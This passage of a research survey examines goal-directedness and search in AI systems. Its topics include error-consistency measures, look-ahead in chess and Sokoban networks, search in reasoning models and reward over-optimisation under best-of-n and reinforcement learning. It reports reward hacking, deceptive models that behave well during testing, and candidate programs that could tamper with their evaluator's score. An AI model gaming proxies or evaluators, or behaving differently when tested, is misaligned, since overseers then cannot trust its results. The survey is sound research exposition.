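where a is the action the system takes and q(a) the probability that the best-fitting goal-seeker would take it. Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker does the same, so the average of log q(a) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since it is equally unlikely to do that by accident.

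In a small grid world, the score fell as the researchers made more of an agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it.

A policy's goal-directedness score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Every policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, just as a bottle cap gets a perfect score if it is scored on behaving as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

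A spectrum makes the thermostat easier to place, but the two proposals concern different quantities. A program that chose a new goal at random before every move and then searched thoroughly for the best way to reach it would do a lot of direct optimisation. But its behaviour as a whole might not fit any single goal, in which case its score would be low.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another behavioural test is to give a model the same task many times and see whether its mistakes agree. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. They divide its error into two parts:

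Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They adapt the formula for multiple-choice answers and for code. For code, they record which tests each attempt passes.

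The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which are now old models. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. The researchers generally ran each task at least 30 times.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Some of this inconsistency may still come from the question rather than the model, because some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can support. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

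Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then let the networks continue from their own outputs. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably.

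Hägele and colleagues conclude that language models, before reinforcement learning, "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system moves from state to state by some rule, as a model does when it adds each token, but it need not move towards a goal. Developers have to train the model to act as an optimiser and, separately, to pursue the right goal. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on long tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained it for. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because better training would make a model pursue such an objective more faithfully. This kind of bias would therefore remain as other errors shrank.

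### Criticism of the "hot mess" results

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with danger. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as almost completely incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that most of the results on model size go against the paper's conclusion. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models' errors were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. According to the essay, the small networks trained to imitate an optimiser had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong goal.

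Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had proposed the "hot mess" theory after a survey in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. As a co-author of the new paper, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised them, but defended the research. Developers train models to make fewer errors, but this puts no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent. Sohl-Dickstein considers high variance with low bias a much better position, because an unintended goal would not persist from one run to the next. Sohl-Dickstein makes a more modest claim about size, that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors.

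In another reply, the team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and acknowledged that the study had not examined whether the errors within a single run agree with one another. This gap is serious because an agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it competently to the end. Its errors across runs could be almost entirely variance, yet every run would show steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which the researchers consider less likely, and one such run could be enough to cause great harm.

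Another objection in the essay is that the paper assumes systems won't be deceptive. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is right once the system acts on its goal, but if it answers correctly throughout testing, there are no errors to divide into bias and variance.

### Systems that pass the same tests

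The most serious objection to classifying by behaviour is that two systems can behave identically on every test and very differently later. Any method that uses only those tests must give them the same label. Deception is an extreme case, but the problem also arises without it. The agents that seek doors and red things are indistinguishable while every door is red. A comment on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* argues that a trained policy may look like a direct optimiser in the situations it was trained on and diverge from one arbitrarily far elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation shows that such differences occur in practice.

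Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer, since their method involves changing the environment as well as observing the system. A maze with blue doors would distinguish those two agents. But the tester has to think of the change that matters, and a deceptive system might recognise the test.

MacDermott and colleagues concede that reverse engineering a network's algorithm might let researchers identify its goals in a way that holds up in new situations. But in 2024 they thought such methods were still in their infancy and behavioural ones were more practical.

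*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and mechanistic evidence, partly because an agent that has a goal may still lack the skill to achieve it. The researchers decode the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its planned moves from its internal activity, then check whether its actions fit them. This could distinguish an agent that misjudges where a wall is from one that isn't trying to reach the exit.

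Classifying systems by mechanism also requires assumptions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a method that trains a classifier on the internal activity of networks, some trained with frequent feedback and others with rare feedback. It rests on the disputable assumption that the networks trained with rare feedback are the goal-directed ones. The paper concludes that neither behaviour nor mechanism can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness, and that calling a system goal-directed only reports how well a particular model fits it. Even if that is correct, inspecting the mechanism can show that two systems with the same test results compute their answers differently. Developers would then have a reason to look for situations in which the two behave differently.

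## Can the same search sit in a loop, in written text or in the weights?

Developers have to know where a system's mechanism is to inspect it. A search can run in an outer loop that calls a model many times, in text the model writes before it answers, or within a single pass through the network. If engineers can move a search between these places without changing it, a classification based on location will put the same optimiser in different classes.

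The four views differ on whether moving the search matters. Suppose developers remove a tree search from the surrounding program and train the model to do it instead. On the internal-search view, the model has become a different kind of system and may now be a mesa-optimiser. On the whole-loop view, the optimiser has lost a part but still contains the search. On the timing view, the two systems are alike because the search still happens after the problem arises. On the behavioural view, they are alike if they make the same choices.

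### One chess model, with the search outside and inside

Schultz and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of board games, including 3.1 billion chess positions with Stockfish's ratings of the moves. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It expresses each estimate as probabilities over 64 ranges of winning chance, so it can assign substantial probability to both winning and losing after a risky sacrifice. Choosing the move with the highest average chance of winning, using a single call to the model, gave an estimated Elo rating of 2923. Scoring each move by its most likely range instead gave 2875.

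In external search, the model runs inside Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero's search relies on a game program for the rules, but here the model also works out the position after each move and lists the legal replies. If an answer has the wrong format, the outer loop gives that position a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. The model updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated positions unlike those in real games.

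At each fork, the outer loop follows the move with the highest value of

V/n + c × P × √N/(1 + n)

where n and N count visits much as in UCB1, V is the total value found on the move's visits and c is a constant. Unlike UCB1, the rule includes a prior probability, P, which is high for moves that the model already rates well. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average value of 0.55, a prior of 0.4 and 60 visits scores about 0.62. One with an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.3 and only 10 visits scores about 0.77, so the search tries it next.

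| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Tree search with random play-outs, 100 simulations | 805 |
| Model alone | 2923 |
| Model with 100 simulations | 2988 |
| Model with 250 simulations | 3088 |
| Model with 500 simulations | 3131 |
| Model with 1,000 simulations | 3157 |
| Model with 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 3474 |

Schultz and colleagues produced these ratings by first rating the players against one another in a tournament of 14,689 games, then converting the results using Stockfish's published ratings, which are for blitz, a fast form of chess. The model's search took about 40 seconds on average with 100 simulations and 12 minutes with 2,000, while Stockfish had two seconds per move. Schultz and colleagues warn that the converted ratings of the searching players are therefore inaccurate. But the ratings within the tournament, which don't depend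 on the conversion, also rose with every increase in simulations.

Training supplied most of the strength in chess, since tree search without the model was very weak. In Connect Four, the model alone scored only 98 points higher than tree search without the model, and giving the model 100 search simulations added another 244 points.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out the search. They built search trees from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, turned each tree into a line of text, and continued training on a mixture of 40% trees and 60% original data. The prompt specifies how many moves ahead to look and how many moves to consider at each position. The model then writes the positions, their values and its final choice in one call, with no outer loop.

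Suppose the model first gives three moves a 60%, 55% and 50% chance of winning. It writes out the position after each move and finds that the opponent's best replies would reduce these chances to 30%, 52% and 45%, so it plays the second move. In one of the paper's examples, the model at first preferred a move to d6, then looked one step further and found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. It also played better as the trees grew, up to four moves wide and two deep. Only the prompt changed, so extra training can't explain the improvement. However, the researchers stopped these games once either side was far ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions, so the results are hard to compare with those for external search.

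A larger tree also gives the model more tokens to compute with. Schultz and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did better on some problems just by producing extra filler tokens. An experimenter could test whether the model's move depends on the tree by changing one of the written values and seeing whether the move changes.

Moving the search into written text also changed it. Monte Carlo tree search selects which branches to visit more often as it runs, whereas the written version fills in a tree whose shape the prompt has fixed. Both look ahead, evaluate positions, pass the values back and choose a move, so this general procedure can run in a loop or in written text.

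### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A search within a single pass leaves no text, so researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. The network had learned to match the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether information about a future move was stored in the activations for the squares involved.

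They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has a single best line of play, consisting of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes more. The paper counts both sides' moves, so the player's next move is the third.

A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's destination square, the probe in this study predicted the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time at its best layer, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

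The probe showed that the information was there, but the network might not have been using it. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, copying the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

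They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 connections to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but a system can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines, and they didn't identify an objective it would use to compare them.

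Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 positions with two good moves, each of which the network would play about half the time. Disrupting the square for the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as would happen if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, but couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

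The network may not play the right move even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would play if its computation stopped after a given layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move read from an earlier layer was the winning one but the final output was different. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, with probes predicting the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

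The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and many of the abandoned solutions were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective did not cause these errors, because tree search with the original training settings gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded that move.

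This complicates the claim that the network contains a search, because a search chooses moves by score. Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it had chosen. An outer loop that compared just those two positions would then have chosen the winning move. The full Leela engine solves these puzzles when it has enough time to search, so the same weights can produce different moves with and without a loop around them.

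### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Studies of Sokoban provide better evidence of how a network might choose between plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The studies below examine DRC, a type of network that runs its three layers three times before each action. It learned to play through model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in search algorithm or model of the rules.

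Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two probes. For every square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the other the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

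The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. They edited the agent's activations along directions the probes had learned, marking the short route as one the agent would never use and adding an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. In the box levels, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

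Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Their interventions are good evidence that the plans affect the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the network seems to form an unworkable route and then replace it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. By changing the network's activations, they could redirect a box in 49% of attempts on average, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked.

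They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. The benefit of extra time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by comparing plans.

An overlapping team reached a different conclusion by studying the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many of the network's channels work as maps of the grid, each for one direction of movement. A high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. The network builds its plan as follows:

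1. It starts short pieces of route beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route develop.
4. Where routes conflict, the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the others.

When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those 59 channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the competing directions left both routes active. This is direct evidence of a mechanism that selects between routes, which the 2024 study had not found.

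Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function. The case for search is fairly strong, because the network develops alternative routes and the strength of their activations determines which one survives. The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a value function that matched the reward would give longer routes lower values, but the activations don't track route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer route.

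The preference for short routes therefore comes from the way the process runs, and no stored score represents it. The targets do generate positive activations, which could count as a simple objective. Whether they meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on how literally one takes "explicitly represents".

### Whether written reasoning is search

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. Suppose such a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. It might first write 8 + 8 + 7 + 4, which is 27 and too high. It might then write 8 × 4 − 8, which is 24 but leaves out the 7, and then (7 − 8/8) × 4, which works. At face value this is explicit search, since the model proposes three candidates and checks each against the target. Another model might go straight to the third candidate.

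A search within one chain of thought is different from a search over possible chains, though the two are easy to confuse. Sandmann and colleagues cite François Chollet's description of reasoning models, in which the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the chains that succeeded. Training is therefore a search over chains, but the finished model could still write a single line of reasoning without considering alternatives.

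An outer loop can also search over pieces of text. In Tree of Thoughts (2023), the model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and expands the promising ones. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which produces one linear sequence. The loop can use a standard algorithm such as depth-first search, so an observer can see where it branches. Its success depends on the scoring, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search guided by a checking model may fail when the checker's errors compound.

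The evidence for search without an outer loop is mixed. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban agent's revised plans with the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that corrects itself partway through a chain of thought. These corrections look like backtracking, but the comparison concerns only the text the model writes.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for the same pattern in a model that reasons without writing. The model repeats a block of four layers many times before it answers, and the researchers tracked how its probabilities for the possible answers changed. It first spread probability over several answers, then favoured one, and either settled on it or moved to another. It backtracked in 32% of cases, which improved accuracy by 34%. Replacing the plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones shortened the exploration by 54%.

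The model therefore spent longer on harder choices, as a search would. However, the question supplied the candidate answers, and their probabilities could shift as evidence accumulated without the model testing each answer separately. The Sokoban study provides stronger evidence of search because the researchers identified how the network builds and removes routes.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) gives reason for doubt, arguing that reasoning models typically commit to a line of reasoning without evaluating which direction would be best. It proposes pausing after each step to estimate how likely several directions are to succeed and how much computation each would need, then choosing among them. However, its claim about reasoning models is the motivation for this new method, not an experimental result.

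Schultz and colleagues review earlier findings that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Hägele and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, whereas the longer ones should have been more accurate if length usually meant a more thorough search. This doesn't rule out search, because a model may also write more when an attempt is going badly.

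Some chains probably contain search and others don't, even when the same model writes them. "Reasoning model" describes how developers trained a system and what its output looks like, so we can't tell from the name alone whether the system compares alternatives. We could check with interventions like those used on chess and Sokoban networks. In the example with 24, an experimenter could delete the failed attempts and make the model answer immediately. If it is right just as often, it probably didn't need those attempts to find the answer.

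### What changes when the search moves

Location says little about whether a system searches. It matters much more for how far developers can control and inspect the search.

| Where the search runs | Adjusting the budget | Following the search | Swapping the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop around the board-game model | Set any number of simulations | Read the stored positions, values and visit counts | Change the scoring code |
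| Tree written by the board-game model | Request a tree size within the trained range | Read the text, if the choice really depends on it | Retrain, or alter the values as the model writes them |
| Sokoban network | Add thinking time, with limited benefit | Use probes or analyse the weights | Not yet demonstrated |
| One pass through Leela's network | Fixed at 15 layers | Use probes and interventions | No objective identified |

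Extra thinking time helps the Sokoban network, but only up to a point. In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 slightly reduced the gain. The researchers also adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every grid up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, however much time it had.

The network also sometimes gains planning time early in a level by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. A search inside the weights can therefore affect how much computation it gets, so a developer who limits the computation per action may not limit the total.

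A search is much harder to inspect when it happens in the weights. Several research teams have studied the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million parameters, yet 21 of its 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. A search tree written out in text is much easier to read, but people can rely on it only if the text affects the choice.

The objective may be the hardest part of the search to move. A programmer who wanted the board-game model to play for draws could have the outer loop score each position by how close its winning chance is to 50%, without changing the model's weights. A model that writes out its own tree has learned to fill in chances of winning and choose the highest, so a request for draws might have no effect. Researchers have changed the Sokoban network's route and strengthened its planning mechanism enough to solve a 40-by-40 level, but they haven't given the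 network a different goal.

### What would settle the dispute

The most informative experiment would change the objective of the search in each of the three locations. Researchers could train three versions of one model to solve Sokoban levels equally well, one searching in an outer loop, one in written text and one within the weights. They would then try to make each version keep the boxes off the targets, without further training. If all three did this competently, the location of the search would matter little to how the system pursues a goal. If only the version with the outer loop did, classifying systems by where they search would capture an important difference, because a search inside the weights would be tied to the goal it had learned.

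The swap has to change the goal, not just the network's information about the level. Some channels in the Sokoban network mark where the targets are. If researchers moved a mark to an empty square and the agent pushed a box there, it might still have its original goal but be wrong about where the targets are. Making the agent avoid squares it still represents as targets would be much stronger evidence that they had found and changed its goal.

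To test whether a reasoning model is searching, an experimenter would need to find a point where it rates two candidates, swap the ratings and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. The ratings might be in the text or in the activations. If the model then reliably chose the other candidate, this would be good evidence that it was searching. If its choice stayed the same wherever the experimenter swapped the ratings, the apparent comparison probably didn't determine the answer.

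## Does search over-optimise a flawed measure more than training does?

An outer loop lets developers give a search a new objective, but that objective is usually another proxy. The internal-search view predicts that a system that searches will over-optimise this proxy more than one that doesn't. Marino and colleagues' simulated robots fit this prediction, but their extra search was added to training. To find out whether search over-optimises more than training does, researchers would have to apply each method separately to the same starting model, using the same proxy.

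Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, in the experiments that used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### One reward model, optimised in two ways

The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies, using either best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples or reinforcement learning.

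One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n picked, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
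| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 samples the system found the right answer, but with 100 it replaced it with a bad one that the proxy scored higher. The gold model also has faults, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, so the study's conclusions are based on averages over many prompts.

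Gao and colleagues tracked both methods by their KL divergence from the starting model. If π is the optimised model and π₀ the starting one, this is

KL = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), over answers y drawn from π

For example, if the optimised model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in eight, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.08 (using natural logarithms).

Best-of-n has an exact formula:

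KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from u, the share of the starting model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its probability density is n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.40 for 10 samples, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

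No such formula exists for reinforcement learning, so the researchers measured the divergence during training.

### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

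Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the height at that point is βd.

The coefficients in the next table are illustrative, not the study's.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
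|---|---|---|
| α and β | 1 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.39 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Gain in gold score at a KL divergence of 25 | 0 | 1.39 |

Best-of-n peaks here at about 1,400 samples. At a KL divergence of 25, in the last row, it has lost everything it gained, while reinforcement learning is still improving. But best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach that divergence. The last row therefore compares an impractical amount of search with a moderate amount of training, and on its own it doesn't show that search is much more dangerous.

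Gao and colleagues use a common fourfold division of Goodhart effects to explain why the gold score falls. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helped. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments.

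### What the comparison says about search

In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than search did, to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked somewhat higher.

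The proxy score is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing search with training, because both methods try to raise it. A model's behaviour can change greatly in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL divergence without adding optimisation. A small, well-aimed change can also add a lot of optimisation with little KL divergence.

These results count against the claim that search is the riskier class, because both methods exploited the same flaws in the proxy and neither was better throughout. They don't show that the two are equally safe in general. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, all the prompts came from one collection, and the researchers mostly used default training settings. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

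Best-of-n is also an unusually limited form of search. Every sample comes from the same starting model, so the search stays close to that model's ordinary answers. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and the changes add up. FunSearch is similar because it starts each round from the best programs of earlier rounds. An evolutionary loop may therefore over-optimise more like training than like best-of-n, even though the model's weights never change. Testing this would require adding such a loop to the comparison, with the same proxy and gold model.

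Search has the practical advantage that a developer who notices best-of-n over-optimising can lower n for the next prompt, while undoing too much training means going back to an earlier version of the model. In the experiments, a penalty on KL divergence during training didn't help with this, because it worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence.

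### Proofs about best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the winner's curse in auctions to explain why picking the answer with the highest proxy score eventually backfires. Just as the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the proxy overrates.

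Their analysis also gives a reason to expect search and training to behave alike. Suppose developers maximise the average proxy score minus a penalty of KL/λ, where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(λ × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to train a network towards this policy, while a sampling method can approximate it without training. If the network and the sampling method have the same probability distribution over answers, they over-optimise equally, even if they work differently inside.

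Khalaf and colleagues describe several methods that rely less on the highest score:

- Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with odds proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). For three answers scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with λ = 2, the chances are about 15%, 26% and 59%. A large λ makes it ordinary best-of-n, and a λ near zero makes it a random pick.
- Best-of-Poisson picks the highest score but draws the number of samples at random each time. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, and developers have only one number to set.
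- HedgeTune chooses the settings for these methods, using answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, to find where the true score peaks.

The search for a peak relies on a theorem which the paper calls the "inevitability of reward hacking". Under this theorem, as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The name overstates the result, since the theorem allows steady improvement.

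The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is in the top 0.1% or between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average worth of the chosen answer is 0.50 with one sample, 0.67 with three, 0.10 with 100 and almost 1 with 10,000. It rises, falls and rises again, as the gold scores for the riddle did. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Developers who tune n by looking for a single peak are making a similar assumption, and should check it over a wide range of n.

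*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose system in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise. HedgeTune partly answers this, because it can locate the peak for a particular task if someone supplies true scores. The argument is stronger for work that people can't judge reliably, because there are then no true scores to tune with.

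### Average reward and win rate

Whether best-of-n is a good method also depends on how researchers measure success. In an earlier analysis, Huang and colleagues measured success by average true reward and assumed that the proxy's scores were close to the true ones in squared error. They proved that, under these assumptions, best-of-n is suboptimal and a more complicated version, which penalises answers the starting model would rarely give, does better. In practice, though, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more complicated version.

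In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) think the earlier assumptions caused this mismatch. Multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer has the highest score. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so a true numerical reward may not exist. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats one drawn from the starting model, with a tie counting as half a win. They judge the proxy by how often it gets such comparisons wrong.

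By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. It still over-optimises when n is too large, and an accurate proxy doesn't prevent this. For example, suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible proxy score, and the proxy ranks all the others correctly. The proxy then misranks only about 0.2% of random pairs of answers.

| Samples | Chance of choosing a worthless answer | Win rate |
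|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 30 | 3% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1% |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row. Only the amount of selection changes, and with enough selection the rare error becomes the usual outcome. Reinforcement learning could have the same problem, because if a model produces a worthless answer during training and is rewarded for it, it becomes more likely to produce that answer again.

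Sriraman and Block also propose a version of best-of-n that penalises answers far outside the starting model's usual range. They prove that, with suitable settings, it is still optimal and doesn't perform worse as n grows. So a system can draw a very large number of candidates without over-optimising if its rule for choosing among them accounts for where the proxy is unreliable. They also show that the version recommended by Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse than this one on win rate.

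### Flawed evaluators in discovery loops

Reward models score some outputs incorrectly. The evaluators in program-writing systems are ordinary code and can be exact, but they may still check the wrong thing. While testing AgentDiscover, in which an agent runs its own search, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found three kinds of flaw in evaluators they had taken from earlier research.

Some evaluators checked too little. One task was to remove noise from a signal, and its evaluator didn't check that the output was as long as the input. An output of two points scored 0.926, while the true signal would have scored only 0.727. Another task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. Its evaluator didn't check that the output kept the original rows, and a table of identical made-up rows scored 0.994, while the best legitimate solution scored 0.737.

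Other evaluators ran the candidate program in the same process as the scoring code, so a candidate could interfere with the calculation or output its own score.

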